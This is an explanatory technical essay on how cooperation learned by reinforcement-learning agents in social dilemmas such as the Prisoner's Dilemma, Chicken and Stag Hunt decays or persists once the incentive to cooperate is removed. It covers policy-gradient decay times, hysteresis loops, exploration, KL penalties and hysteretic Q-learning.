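# How Learned Cooperation Decays When Training Continues and Cooperation No Longer Pays

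## What it means for cooperation to stop paying

Reinforcement learning trains an artificial agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself so that actions that brought more reward become more frequent. Several agents that learn this way in a shared environment can end up cooperating, provided that cooperation brings each of them more reward than the alternative. If the reward for cooperating then goes away and the agents keep learning, does the cooperation go away too, and how quickly? If some of it remains, do the agents now cooperate for its own sake, or is there a more ordinary explanation?

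In *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018) ran a small version of this experiment. Two agents repeatedly played a game in which each could cooperate or defect and earned more by defecting. Each started by cooperating a quarter of the time. A third program, the planner, observed their moves and gave them extra rewards or penalties of up to 3 points. After 4,000 episodes, the probability of mutual cooperation was 98.7%, averaged over ten runs. The experimenters then switched the planner off and let the agents keep learning for another 4,000 episodes, and the probability fell to 0.48%.

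The planner first rewarded cooperation, then shifted to punishing defection, which by then took less intervention. Because defection had become rare, the planner ended up handing out almost no rewards or punishments. When it was switched off, the agents therefore lost hardly any bonus, and the main change was that a defector would no longer be punished. An incentive is the difference between what two actions earn, so it can vanish without any change in what a cooperating agent receives.

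### Policies and payoffs

A policy is the rule, stored in an agent's parameters, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the agent's task as choosing the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. The planner experiment used a very simple policy with one parameter, θ, which set the probability of cooperating to e^θ/(1 + e^θ).

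Policy gradient methods improve a policy by small steps. The agent acts, sees what return followed, and shifts its parameters so that actions with high returns become more likely relative to actions with low ones. In symbols, each step changes the parameters by

Δθ = η · E[ Q(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s) ]

Here π(a | s) is the probability of action a in situation s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of parameter change that makes that action more likely. Q(s, a) is the agent's expected return after taking that action, η is the step size, and E is an average over the situations and actions that the agent's own policy produces. The formula includes the returns from cooperating and defecting but not the agent's reasons for cooperating. An action that the agent almost never takes contributes almost nothing to the average.

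A social dilemma is a game in which all do better if all cooperate, but each has some reason to defect. With two players and two moves, four payoffs describe it:

- R, the reward for mutual cooperation
- S, the "sucker" payoff for cooperating against a defector
- T, the temptation payoff for defecting against a cooperator
- P, the punishment for mutual defection

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) gives the conditions that make a two-player game a social dilemma. Mutual cooperation must yield more than mutual defection (R > P) and more than cooperating alone (R > S). It must also yield more than taking turns exploiting each other (2R > T + S), where T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator. Finally, defecting must yield more than cooperating when the other player cooperates (T > R), when the other player defects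 (P > S), or both.

Those two reasons have names. Greed is T − R, the gain from defecting against a partner who cooperates. Fear is P − S, the loss that an agent avoids by defecting against a partner who defects. Both are payoff differences and nothing more; *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* explicitly sets aside the emotional sense of the words. Baumann and colleagues held R at 3 and P at 1 and varied greed and fear to get the three classic dilemmas:

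| Game | T | S | Greed | Fear | Mutual cooperation with planner | After 4,000 episodes without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Chicken | 3.5 | 2 | 0.5 | −1 | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag Hunt | 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 99.1% | 99.6% |

The last column can be explained by the payoff gap, which is how much more an agent earns by defecting than by cooperating, given what its partner does. If the partner cooperates with probability q, the gap is q × greed + (1 − q) × fear. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the gap is 1 whatever the partner does, so defecting always earns more. In Chicken, defecting earns more only when q is above two thirds, and in Stag Hunt only when q is below one half.

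A set of policies is an equilibrium if no agent gains by changing only its own. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in Stag Hunt but not in the other two games. The Stag Hunt agents started at 25% cooperation, where defecting earned more, and the planner raised cooperation above 50%. Above that level, cooperating earned more even without the planner, so switching the planner off did not remove the incentive to cooperate. "Incentive removal" should therefore mean a change after which cooperating no longer earns an agent more than defecting, not just the end of a bonus.

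Most games of interest have more than two moves, and no single move counts as defection. In a game that Leibo and colleagues call Gathering, two players collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the rival. The researchers classify a whole policy as cooperative or not by how often it fires the beam. Cooperativeness in this game is a matter of degree, so any claim that cooperation "survived" depends on the cutoff the experimenter chooses.

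### Repeated play

Agents that meet again can cooperate without a planner, because each can respond to a defection in a later round. How much that response matters depends on the discount factor δ, the weight of the next round relative to the present one. The discount factor can also represent the probability of a next round.

The harshest way to enforce cooperation is permanent retaliation: cooperate until the partner defects once, then defect forever. Against such a partner, an agent that always cooperates collects R in every round, worth R/(1 − δ) in total. An agent that defects collects T once and P from then on, worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

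δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

*Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) uses T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1 as its standard values. With these values, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. Two players who would each answer a defection by defecting forever are therefore in equilibrium if the probability of another round is at least 0.5.

Greed is the numerator of that threshold, but fear does not appear in it, because S never arises between two players who both cooperate from the start. Fear matters once the partner's strategy is in doubt. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, also work out when the retaliating strategy is the better choice against a partner who is equally likely to retaliate or to defect always. With S = 0 and the other payoffs as above, their condition gives δ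 ≥ 0.6. Between 0.5 and 0.6, then, cooperation is an equilibrium but a poor bet for an agent that is unsure of its partner. (Always defecting is also an equilibrium, at any δ.)

With practice, people behave roughly as this theory predicts. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled laboratory data on 2,415 subjects. In their first repeated game, subjects opened with cooperation 34% of the time when mutual cooperation could not be an equilibrium and 51% of the time when it could. By the seventh game, experience had reduced the first rate to 14%, but the second was still only 49%.

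### How the incentive disappears

Cooperation can stop being the better choice in several ways, and a learner experiences them differently. The simplest is the end of a bonus. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, an extra 3 points for every cooperative move lowers greed (T − R) from 2 to −1 and fear (P − S) from 1 to −2, so cooperating is better against any partner. When the bonus ends, both values return to what they were, and defecting is better against any partner in a single round. In this case, an agent cooperating with another cooperator sees its reward drop from 6 to 3, but it can't tell from the drop alone that defecting would now earn 5.

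Cooperation can also become the worse choice if the payoffs stay the same but future rounds count for less, meaning the discount factor δ falls. Against an opponent that responds to one defection by defecting forever, cooperating earns a discounted average of 3 per round at any δ, while defecting earns 5(1 − δ) + δ. Defecting therefore earns only 1.4 at δ = 0.9, but at δ = 0.3 it earns 3.8, which is more than cooperating does.

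Cooperation can also lose its advantage when partners stop reciprocating. The threshold of 0.5 assumes a partner who answers defection with defection. Defecting earns 2 more per round than cooperating against a partner who always cooperates, and 1 more against one who always defects. A cooperating agent's reward falls from 3 to 0 as soon as its partner switches to constant defection, but if the partner only stops retaliating, the agent notices no change until it defects.

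*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) found that whether agents learned to cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma depended on their training partners. Agents trained with a varied pool of partners converged on cooperation. Others trained only against a fixed partner, which adapted to its opponent within each episode but no longer learned from one episode to the next. These agents learned to extort the partner and took the larger share of the reward. When two of these extorters then trained against each other, they moved back towards cooperation.

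All of these cases involve active penalty, meaning that training continues in situations where defection earns more reward, so the updates push against cooperation. Cooperation can also be neglected, when later training never involves it, as when an agent that learned to share resources goes on to train alone at navigation. The average in the policy gradient formula then includes no situation in which the agent could cooperate or defect, so no update directly trains that choice. The behaviour may still change, because the same parameters often serve several tasks and an update for one can disturb another. But neglect is a much weaker test of a cooperative disposition than active penalty, and results from one should not be treated as evidence about the other.

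### Training on, or testing a frozen agent

A frozen agent is one whose parameters no longer change. Testing it under new incentives shows how its existing policy responds to them, but not whether further training would change the policy. For example, the one-number agents in Baumann and colleagues' planner experiment have a policy that takes no input, so freezing them at the end of the first phase would have kept them cooperating in about 99% of games under any payoffs. When training continued instead, their cooperation fell to under 1%.

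The frozen test is more informative with language models, since the prompt can describe the incentives. Pal and colleagues varied the cost of cooperating in the prompts without training the models. Claude Sonnet 4 cooperated unless its partner had just exploited it, and it kept this strategy at every cost below the point where mutual cooperation lost its advantage altogether. GPT-5 cooperated less as the cost rose, but this was not decay, because it was applying a policy that already depended on the stated payoffs. The experiment did not test what a few thousand training updates would do to either model, including whether Claude's cooperation would hold up.

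In *After Cooperation Is Learned*, Hao, Yue and colleagues (2026) start with an agent whose cooperation they have verified, continue training it, and pause at fixed intervals to test the policy with learning switched off. They count cooperation as lost only after five failed tests in a row, so that one noisy result is not mistaken for a collapse. They call cooperation's survival under this procedure "cooperation maintenance". The term describes behaviour over a period of training and does not specify its cause.

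### What persistence can mean

Cooperation may persist simply because it is still the best response. This was true of the Stag Hunt agents. Each had a partner who cooperated about 99% of the time and would have lost almost a full point per game by defecting, so their 99.6% cooperation rate doesn't suggest an attachment to cooperation. The old bonus had determined which of two equilibria they reached, an example of hysteresis, the dependence of present behaviour on past incentives.

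Cooperation may also persist because the agents learn slowly. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium in Chicken, but its average probability was still 53.8% after 4,000 episodes without the planner, with a standard deviation of 29 points across the ten runs. The same kind of agents, trained from the start without a planner, reached 3.7% in as many episodes. The decline was therefore probably unfinished. A slow decline is plausible because greed in this version of Chicken is half what it is in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A network may also have lost the ability to learn anything new (loss of plasticity), in which case its cooperation could last indefinitely for reasons unrelated to cooperation.

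The remaining interpretation is that cooperation has become a stable value, meaning a disposition to cooperate for its own sake, even when cooperating lowers reward. A policy consisting of one number cannot represent such a disposition. A large network might, but to show this it would have to keep cooperating in situations where cooperation lowers its reward and it is demonstrably still able to learn. Even then, whenever the agent defects and gets more reward for it, policy gradient training makes defection more likely, whatever the reason for its earlier cooperation.

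## How fast a reward-driven learner gives up cooperating

Once defecting earns more than cooperating, policy gradient training pushes an agent towards defecting, but the push can be so weak at first that cooperation appears unchanged for a long time. The calculation below shows that this happens even with a very simple, idealised learner that has one parameter and faces one situation with a fixed payoff gap. It does not describe any particular trained system.

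### One parameter and a constant payoff gap

Take an agent that cooperates with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), the same one-number policy as in the planner experiment. Let g be the payoff gap in favour of defecting, and suppose it never changes, as in Baumann and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma. The agent's expected reward falls by g for each unit of p, and a small change in θ changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. Plain gradient ascent with learning rate η therefore gives

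dθ/dt = −ηg · p(1 − p)

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the agent cooperates half the time, but only about 0.001 when it cooperates 99.9% of the time. It also equals 1/(2 + e^θ + e^−θ), so adding up the time spent at each value of θ on the way down to zero, where p is one half, gives

time to reach one half = (2θ + e^θ − e^−θ)/(ηg)

For a strongly cooperative agent, the e^θ term dominates. It equals the odds of cooperating, p/(1 − p), so if defection is ten times rarer at the start, the delay is almost ten times longer.

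The natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities rather than its parameters. For this agent, it equals the plain gradient divided by p(1 − p), which gives dθ/dt = −ηg and a decay time of θ/(ηg). The table gives the decay times for both gradients in units of 1/(ηg).

| Starting cooperation | θ | Time to 50%, plain gradient | Time to 50%, natural gradient |
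|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2 | 13 | 2.2 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 108 | 4.6 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 1,013 | 6.9 |

The growth in delay down each column can be compared between the two methods, although their learning rates are not directly comparable. Raising initial cooperation from 90% to 99.9% multiplies the delay by 76 under the plain gradient and by 3 under the natural gradient. Both agents have the same starting policy and face the same temptation, so a long delay before collapse can come from the parameterisation alone.

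The decline is also uneven. The plain learner takes 1,013 units to fall from 99.9% to 50% cooperation. It stays above 99% for the first 905 units and drops from 90% to 50% in the last 13. An experimenter who stopped after 900 units would see cooperation still above 99% and report that it had persisted.

The same equation with its sign reversed describes how the agent learned to cooperate. If cooperating used to earn g more than defecting, going from 50% to 99.9% cooperation also took 1,013 units. Unlearning therefore takes as long as learning did if the old and new gaps are equal, and twice as long if the new gap is half the old one. This holds for the natural gradient too.

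*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) studied the slowdown in a game where a player wins by matching an opponent's choice of heads or tails. The opponent played heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails from then on. A softmax policy gradient learner (the many-action version of the agent above) was slow to switch because each action's update is proportional to that action's own probability, and the learner had come to choose tails only rarely. Its total loss relative to the best fixed choice grew roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. The loss stayed nearly constant for Hedge, an algorithm whose updates lack that factor.

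Learners without the factor can still be slow if they have a long history of payoffs to outweigh. In *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025), the payoffs of rock-paper-scissors changed every 3,000 iterations. Hedge and a related learner slowed down markedly after each change because they were in effect averaging all the payoffs they had received.

### What the one-parameter model leaves out

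The model has only two actions, and adding a third can make the delay much longer. In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) gave a learner three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. When it started by choosing them with probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94%, it was close to the best policy after about 100 iterations. When it started with 1%, 5% and 94% instead, it took over 7,000.

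Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, explain why. Suppose an agent nearly always takes the second-best action. Any worse action that it sometimes tries lowers its average reward, so the usual action looks better than average and gains further ground on the best one. With these payoffs, the best action catches up only if it is at least four times as likely as the worst. Unlike the two-action agent, an agent that mostly cooperates and occasionally does something useless can therefore become more firmly cooperative for a while, even though defecting pays more.

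Mei and Osband also trained a neural network to give the same wrong digit for every image, for between 1 and 10,000 steps, and then rewarded it for correct answers for another 10,000 steps. Under ordinary policy gradient, the final error rose steadily with the length of the wrong training. The task does not involve cooperation, but the result suggests that the dependence on starting depth is not limited to one-parameter agents.

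This analysis also omits changes in the partner's behavior. With the repeated-game payoffs used earlier, the payoff gap is twice as large against a cooperator as against a defector, so decay slows as both agents cooperate less. Where fear exceeds greed, each agent's defections widen the gap for the other, so the decline speeds up. In Chicken, the gap falls to zero before cooperation is gone.

The agent also has no memory. An agent that remembers the last round has a separate probability of cooperating after each outcome, and training rarely updates the probabilities for outcomes that rarely occur. Its partner may remember too, and if the partner retaliates, defecting may not pay at all. Long sequences of situations also slow learning, because the value of an action now depends on what the agent has learned to do later. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*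 (2021) gives an example of this in which the probability of the best action keeps falling during a long initial stage, even with exact gradients.

Finally, a large network uses the same parameters in many situations. Mei and Osband give an example with one parameter and two equally common situations. An action gains 10 reward in the first and loses 100 in the second. The drift is −45 · p(1 − p), which is the equation above with g replaced by the average gap. Plain policy gradient therefore eliminates the action in both situations, including the one where it increases reward. Conversely, if cooperating lowers reward by 1 in half of the situations and raises it by 3 in the other half, and one parameter controls both, training will increase cooperation everywhere. Anyone who examined only the situations where cooperating lowers reward would see what looks like loyalty.

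### Learning from samples

The derivation used the exact average in the policy gradient formula, but real learners estimate it from the actions they take. At p = 0.999, a batch of 100 choices contains no defection about 90% of the time (0.999^100 ≈ 0.905), so most batches give the learner no evidence of what defecting would earn.

Those rare defections cause nearly all of the expected change in θ. Most implementations subtract a baseline from each reward, typically the agent's current expected reward, so that an action becomes more likely only if it did better than expected. With this baseline, each sampled cooperation lowers θ by ηg(1 − p)² and each sampled defection lowers it by ηgp². At p = 0.999, a cooperation lowers θ by about a millionth of ηg and a defection lowers it by almost ηg, so defections account for 99.9% of the expected change despite being rare. A single run can therefore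 show no movement for hundreds of choices and then a visible drop. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024), which covers choice problems with a single situation, proves that the sampled method eventually reaches the best action. It also finds that this method has the same plateaus as the exact one and the same sensitivity to the starting policy.

Sampling makes the natural gradient much less smooth. Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* that this kind of update divides by the probability of the sampled action, while in the ordinary softmax update that division cancels out. At 99.9% cooperation, the update from a sampled defection is therefore multiplied by about 1,000. If ηg is 0.01, cooperation barely changes until the first defection, which takes 1,000 choices on average. That defection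 lowers θ by about 10, and cooperation drops from 99.9% to 4%.

The learner may also never give up cooperating. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) trained the one-parameter agent by sampled natural gradient on two actions with rewards of 1 and 0, using a baseline of −1. Both rewards were above the baseline, so taking either action made the agent more likely to take it again. With three different step sizes, 5%, 14% and 22% of 100 runs settled on the action with zero reward. Those runs were short, but the paper's formula for the chance of being stuck forever gives about 99% for an agent that starts with a 99.9% probability of taking the worse action and uses a step size of 0.1.

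Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) prove in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* that, when all rewards are positive and there is no baseline, plain softmax gradient escapes this trap but natural gradient may not. During an unbroken run of n cooperative choices, the natural gradient learner's chance of defecting shrinks exponentially with n, so it may never defect again. The plain learner's chance shrinks only about as fast as 1/n, which is slow enough that it is bound to defect eventually. However, *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that the sampled natural gradient does reach the best policy if the baseline is the agent's expected reward. If an agent's cooperation never decays, the baseline is therefore worth checking before concluding that the agent values cooperation.

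Sampling also matters for language models. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model answer the same prompt several times. It compares each answer's reward with the group's average and divides the difference by the spread of rewards in the group. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward part of the update is zero when all the rewards in a group are equal. The chance that a group contains a rare answer is roughly the group size times that answer's probability, according to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026). If a model defects once in a thousand answers, only about 0.8% of groups of eight would contain both cooperation and defection.

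Dividing by the spread of rewards partly offsets this. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) shows that for right-or-wrong rewards the gradient's size is at most a multiple of √(p(1 − p)), which shrinks much more slowly than p(1 − p). A one-parameter agent moving at the speed √(p(1 − p)), as it would with very large groups, takes 2(e^(θ/2) − e^(−θ/2))/η for p to fall to one half, or 5, 20 and 63 units of 1/η from the three starting points in the table. The payoff gap drops out because the spread of rewards is proportional to it, so in this idealised case, with no other source of variation in reward, the size of the temptation would not affect how fast cooperation erodes.

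### Exploration, entropy bonuses and penalties for change

An agent explores by taking actions that currently look worse, to learn what they earn. If it acts at random 10% of the time, it defects at least 5% of the time, which lowers the chance that a batch of 100 contains no defection from 90% to about 0.5%. Chung and colleagues prove that sampling every action often enough guarantees convergence to the best one. But for a plain policy gradient learner, random actions provide information without removing the factor p(1 − p), so cooperation declines more steadily but not much faster.

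Exploration has more influence on how fast a value-based learner gives up cooperating. Such a learner stores an estimate of what each action earns and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. It updates its estimate for defecting only when it defects, so it matters whether the incentive to cooperate disappears before exploration has died down. *Intrinsically Motivated Acquisition of Modular Slow Features for Humanoids* (2017) changed the environment of a learner whose exploration decreased over time. The learner adopted the new best policy if the change came while exploration was above a certain threshold, and kept the old one if it came later.

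An entropy bonus rewards the agent for keeping its choices random. If τ is the size of the bonus, the decay equation becomes

dθ/dt = −η · p(1 − p) · (g + τθ)

While the agent mostly cooperates, θ is positive and the bonus speeds up the decline. The bonus also limits how high θ could rise in earlier training. Suppose cooperating used to earn 1 more than defecting and now earns 1 less, with τ = 0.2. Before the reversal, θ levels off at 5, or 99.3% cooperation, however long training with the bonus continues. After the reversal, cooperation falls to one half in about 90 units with the bonus, compared with 158 without it from the same starting point.

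Cooperation then levels off at 0.7% instead of falling to zero. More generally, Leonardos and Piliouras (2020) show in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* that agents with an exploration term come to rest where each action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its payoff divided by the exploration rate. The bonus can therefore leave a little cooperation behind. Its effect is hard to predict in practice. *Magistral* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, describes two runs with the same entropy bonus. Randomness fell when the training data were all mathematics and grew excessively when they also included code.

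A penalty for moving away from the starting policy can preserve cooperation indefinitely. The usual penalty is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the current probabilities have moved from those of a reference policy. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) shows that the best policy under this penalty multiplies each action's reference probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales so the probabilities sum to 1. With two actions, θ therefore ends up at its reference value minus g/β.

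If an agent starts at 99.9% cooperation, can earn 1 more by defecting, and is trained with a KL penalty that uses its starting policy as the reference, it settles at 99.3% cooperation when the penalty's weight β is 0.5 and at 4% when β is 0.1. Even with β = 0.5, cooperation would last only as long as the penalty did. A reference from before the agent learned to cooperate would pull it back towards its earlier behaviour. An entropy bonus is the special case in which the reference treats all actions equally, as *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes. Some training recipes, such as the one in *Learning on the Job* (2025), leave out the penalty. When the penalty is present and every answer in a group earns the same reward, only the penalty changes the policy, moving it towards the reference.

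### Hysteretic Q-learning

*Hysteretic Q-Learning*, by Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, presents an algorithm designed to slow the abandonment of cooperation. It was developed for teams of robots that share a goal but learn independently. In such a team, a good action can earn a low reward just because a teammate was exploring, and a learner that gave every low reward full weight would drop the action too soon.

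Q-learning is a value-based method. After each action it computes the surprise δ, the difference between what the action turned out to be worth and the stored estimate Q, and moves the estimate part of the way. The hysteretic version uses two learning rates:

- Q ← Q + αδ if the surprise is good (δ ≥ 0)
- Q ← Q + βδ if it is bad, with β smaller than α

This β is a learning rate, unrelated to the penalty above. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that setting β equal to α gives ordinary Q-learning, while lowering β towards zero makes the agent ignore outcomes that are worse than it expected.

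Suppose cooperating with a cooperator earned 6 with a bonus and now earns 3 without it, while defecting still earns 5. The agent switches when its estimate for cooperating falls below 5. This takes 4 disappointing rounds with a learning rate of 0.1, and 41 with β = 0.01. The delay does not occur if the incentive was a punishment for defecting. When the punishment ends, the agent discovers the change by defecting and earning more than expected, and it learns from this good surprise at the full rate α.

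Despite the name, a hysteretic agent's unequal learning rates need not produce hysteresis in the general sense of a lasting effect. In the example above, the hysteretic agent also ends up defecting, but later than other agents.

Unequal rates can make a lasting difference when the partner is unpredictable, because the estimates then settle above the true averages. With the earlier Stag Hunt payoffs and a partner who cooperates 30% of the time, cooperating earns 0.9 on average and defecting earns 1.3. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.01, the estimates settle at about 2.4 for cooperating and 1.8 for defecting, so the agent keeps cooperating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same partner, they settle at about 2.4 for cooperating and 3.4 for defecting, so the agent defects. The optimism favours the action with the higher best-case payoff. However, *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement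 Learning* (2018) notes that hysteretic learners still tend to drift to inferior policies when random rewards are misleading.

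## Why past incentives can leave cooperation in place

Most of the learners described so far eventually stop cooperating once defecting earns more, and they differ only in how long they take. Cooperation can also continue permanently after a bonus ends, as it did in the planner experiment's Stag Hunt. Greed and fear determine when this kind of hysteresis can happen.

### Raising and lowering a bonus

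Suppose two agents each receive a bonus b for every cooperative move. If the partner cooperates with probability q, cooperating is the better choice when the bonus exceeds the payoff gap:

b > q × greed + (1 − q) × fear

If both agents defect (q = 0), neither gains by cooperating until the bonus exceeds fear. If both cooperate (q = 1), the bonus only has to exceed greed to sustain cooperation. When fear is larger than greed, some bonuses are too small to start cooperation but large enough to keep it going. An experimenter who slowly raised the bonus and then slowly lowered it would see cooperation begin at one value and end at a lower one. A plot of cooperation against the bonus would show a loop whose width is fear minus greed. A fine of b for defecting has the same effect.

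The three games from the planner experiment, all with R = 3 and P = 1, behave differently:

| Game | Greed | Fear | Cooperation begins | Cooperation ends | After full removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt (T = 2, S = 0) | −1 | 1 | above b = 1 | below b = −1 | mutual cooperation |
| Prisoner's Dilemma (T = 4, S = 0) | 1 | 1 | above b = 1 | below b = 1 | mutual defection |
| Chicken (T = 3.5, S = 2) | 0.5 | −1 | gradually | gradually | a mixture, or one agent defecting |

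In Stag Hunt the loop is 2 points wide and includes a bonus of zero, so cooperation survives the complete removal of the bonus. It would even survive a tax on cooperating of up to 1 point. The bonus needed to start cooperation is smaller if the agents already cooperate sometimes. At 25% cooperation, where the planner's agents began, it is 0.25 × (−1) + 0.75 × 1 = 0.5.

In this Prisoner's Dilemma greed equals fear, so there is no loop.

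In Chicken, cooperating becomes more attractive as the partner cooperates less. Both agents cooperate fully when the bonus is above 0.5. Below that, two agents that always have identical policies settle where cooperating and defecting give the same expected reward. This happens at a cooperation probability of q = (1 + b)/1.5, which falls from 1 to 2/3 as the bonus b falls from 0.5 to 0. Two separate learners are unlikely to stay at this point. If one cooperates slightly more than the other, the other gains by defecting more, which makes cooperating even better for the first. Eventually one always cooperates and the other always defects. Chance or history may decide which agent becomes the defector, but a large past bonus leaves no more cooperation than a small one.

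A Prisoner's Dilemma can have a loop too. With T = 3.5 and S = −1, greed is 0.5 and fear is 2. A bonus of 2.5 starts cooperation, and cooperation survives when the bonus is cut to 1, although a bonus of 1 would never have started it. Below 0.5, cooperation collapses. Removing the bonus entirely leads to defection in every one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Greed and fear are both positive by definition, so without a bonus the gap is positive for every q, and any loop lies entirely at bonuses above zero. An experiment that only reduces the bonus can therefore show cooperation persisting in a game where removing the bonus would end cooperation.

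### Loops under exploration

The calculation above assumes that agents always choose the better action. If they explore, they come to rest where the log-odds of cooperating equal the advantage of cooperating divided by the exploration rate τ. In the symmetric case, this gives

b = fear − q × (fear − greed) + τ ln(q/(1 − q))

A loop exists only if, over some range, more cooperation goes with a smaller bonus. The last term rises with q at a slope of at least 4τ, so τ must be below (fear − greed)/4. This limit is 0.5 for the Stag Hunt above. At τ = 0.2, the loop runs from about −0.36 to 0.36 instead of from −1 to 1. Above 0.5 there is no loop, and cooperation depends only on the current bonus.

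Since exploration changes which states are stable, a temporary change in exploration can have permanent effects, just as a temporary bonus can. *Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games* (Wolpert, Harré and colleagues, 2010) describes an early example that uses taxes. A flat tax shrinks all of a player's payoffs by the same factor, which affects choices in the same way as more exploration. Wolpert and colleagues found that gradually imposing such taxes and then gradually removing them can move two players from a poor equilibrium to one that is better for both. Some sequences of tax changes raise both players' expected payoffs at every small step, while in others one player loses at first and might demand compensation.

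In *Bifurcation Mechanism Design*, Yang, Piliouras and Basanta (2018) proved a theorem about Q-learners that choose actions by a softmax rule. It covers two-player, two-action games in which both matching outcomes are equilibria and exactly one of them gives the highest total payoff. In most such games, temporarily raising exploration above a critical level causes a bifurcation (an abrupt change in the number or stability of equilibria after a small change in a parameter) that leaves only one state in which the agents can rest. The agents move towards that state, and they stay at the better equilibrium when exploration returns to zero.

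In their worked example, the first agent earns 10 if both choose action 1 and 5 if both choose action 2. The second agent earns 2 and 4 in the same cases, and neither earns anything if their actions differ. The agents begin near the second outcome, which has the lower total payoff. The first agent chooses action 1 with 5% probability at an exploration rate of about 1, and the second with 14% probability at a rate of about 2. Raising the first agent's rate to 5 eliminates this resting state. When the rate returns to 1, the first agent chooses action 1 with 99.7% probability. The direction of the move depends on the second agent's exploration rate. If that rate were below about 1.44, the same procedure would lead to the outcome with the lower total payoff.

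The theorem excludes games in which both agents have more to lose by leaving the poorer equilibrium than by leaving the better one. A symmetric Stag Hunt is excluded if P − S is larger than R − T. Mutual defection is then "risk-dominant", which means that defecting is the better choice against a partner who is equally likely to cooperate or defect. More exploration brings the partner's behaviour closer to those equal odds and so favours defection. A bonus, by contrast, can work in any Stag Hunt, because a bonus larger than P − S makes cooperating better whatever the partner does.

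Leonardos and Piliouras showed how exploration can destroy cooperation in such a game, with R = 3, S = 0, T = 2 and P = 1.5. Two agents started near mutual cooperation, explored more and more, and then gradually stopped exploring. They ended at mutual defection, although the payoffs never changed. Leonardos and Piliouras explain the sudden shift to defection with catastrophe theory, the mathematics of how gradual changes cause sudden ones. As exploration rises, the cooperative resting state merges with an unstable one and both disappear.

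If both agents explore equally, the jump occurs at τ ≈ 0.36, by the equation above. Cooperation declines to about 82% by that point and then falls to about 2%. Reducing exploration again does not restore cooperation. Leonardos and Piliouras found that cooperation also collapses if just one agent explores enough. They prove that the resulting gain or loss can be arbitrarily large in some games. If the agents prefer different equilibria, the jump may reverse, depending on when and how much each agent explores.

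Random variation in the sampled rewards can also move learners between cooperation and defection. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, calculated how often Q-learners switch between these two equilibria in a Stag Hunt. The switching rates fall exponentially as the batch size (the number of interactions used for each update) increases. For the payoffs R = 4, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, the exponent is 64 times as large for leaving cooperation as for leaving defection. With large batches, a past incentive can therefore determine behaviour for as long as anyone is likely to observe the learners, but its effect fades sooner with small batches.

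Geng and colleagues also found an exception to the rule that a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma ends in defection. In their game, an agent that cooperates loses 1 and its partner gains 2. Two identical Q-learners explore by choosing at random in a small fraction of rounds. While they cooperate, their occasional defections earn high rewards, so their estimate of the value of defecting slowly rises. When it exceeds their estimate for cooperating, both agents defect and earn little. They now update the estimate for defecting in almost every round, so it drops quickly and cooperation resumes.

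At 1% exploration, the paper's formula implies that the agents cooperate about 99% of the time, even though defecting always earns 1 more. In this game, sustained cooperation requires exploration below about 29% and high enough initial estimates. An earlier bonus could produce such estimates. Because defecting is always the better action, Geng and colleagues attribute the cooperation to biased estimates and insufficient exploration.

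### Agents that value the future

Repeated play gives agents a better reason to keep cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Geng and colleagues studied pairs of learners that remember the previous round and identified two cooperative strategies that can be stable:

- Grim Trigger, the permanent retaliation described earlier, requires a discount factor above the cost of cooperating divided by its benefit to the partner.
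- Win-Stay, Lose-Shift cooperates after rounds in which both agents made the same move and defects after the others. It requires a discount factor above the cost divided by the difference between benefit and cost.

With a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1, the thresholds are 0.2 and 0.25. Always defecting is also stable. A temporary bonus could therefore move two such agents from defection to cooperation, and they could keep cooperating after it ended, even though each round on its own is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

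The agents can also learn to cooperate without a bonus. In simulations with these payoffs and a discount factor of 0.999, learners that started by always defecting later learned Win-Stay, Lose-Shift. Under that strategy, after one accidental defection, both agents defect once and then cooperate again. Grim Trigger doesn't recover from such accidents, and the analysis shows that it becomes unstable when agents weight the future heavily and explore little.

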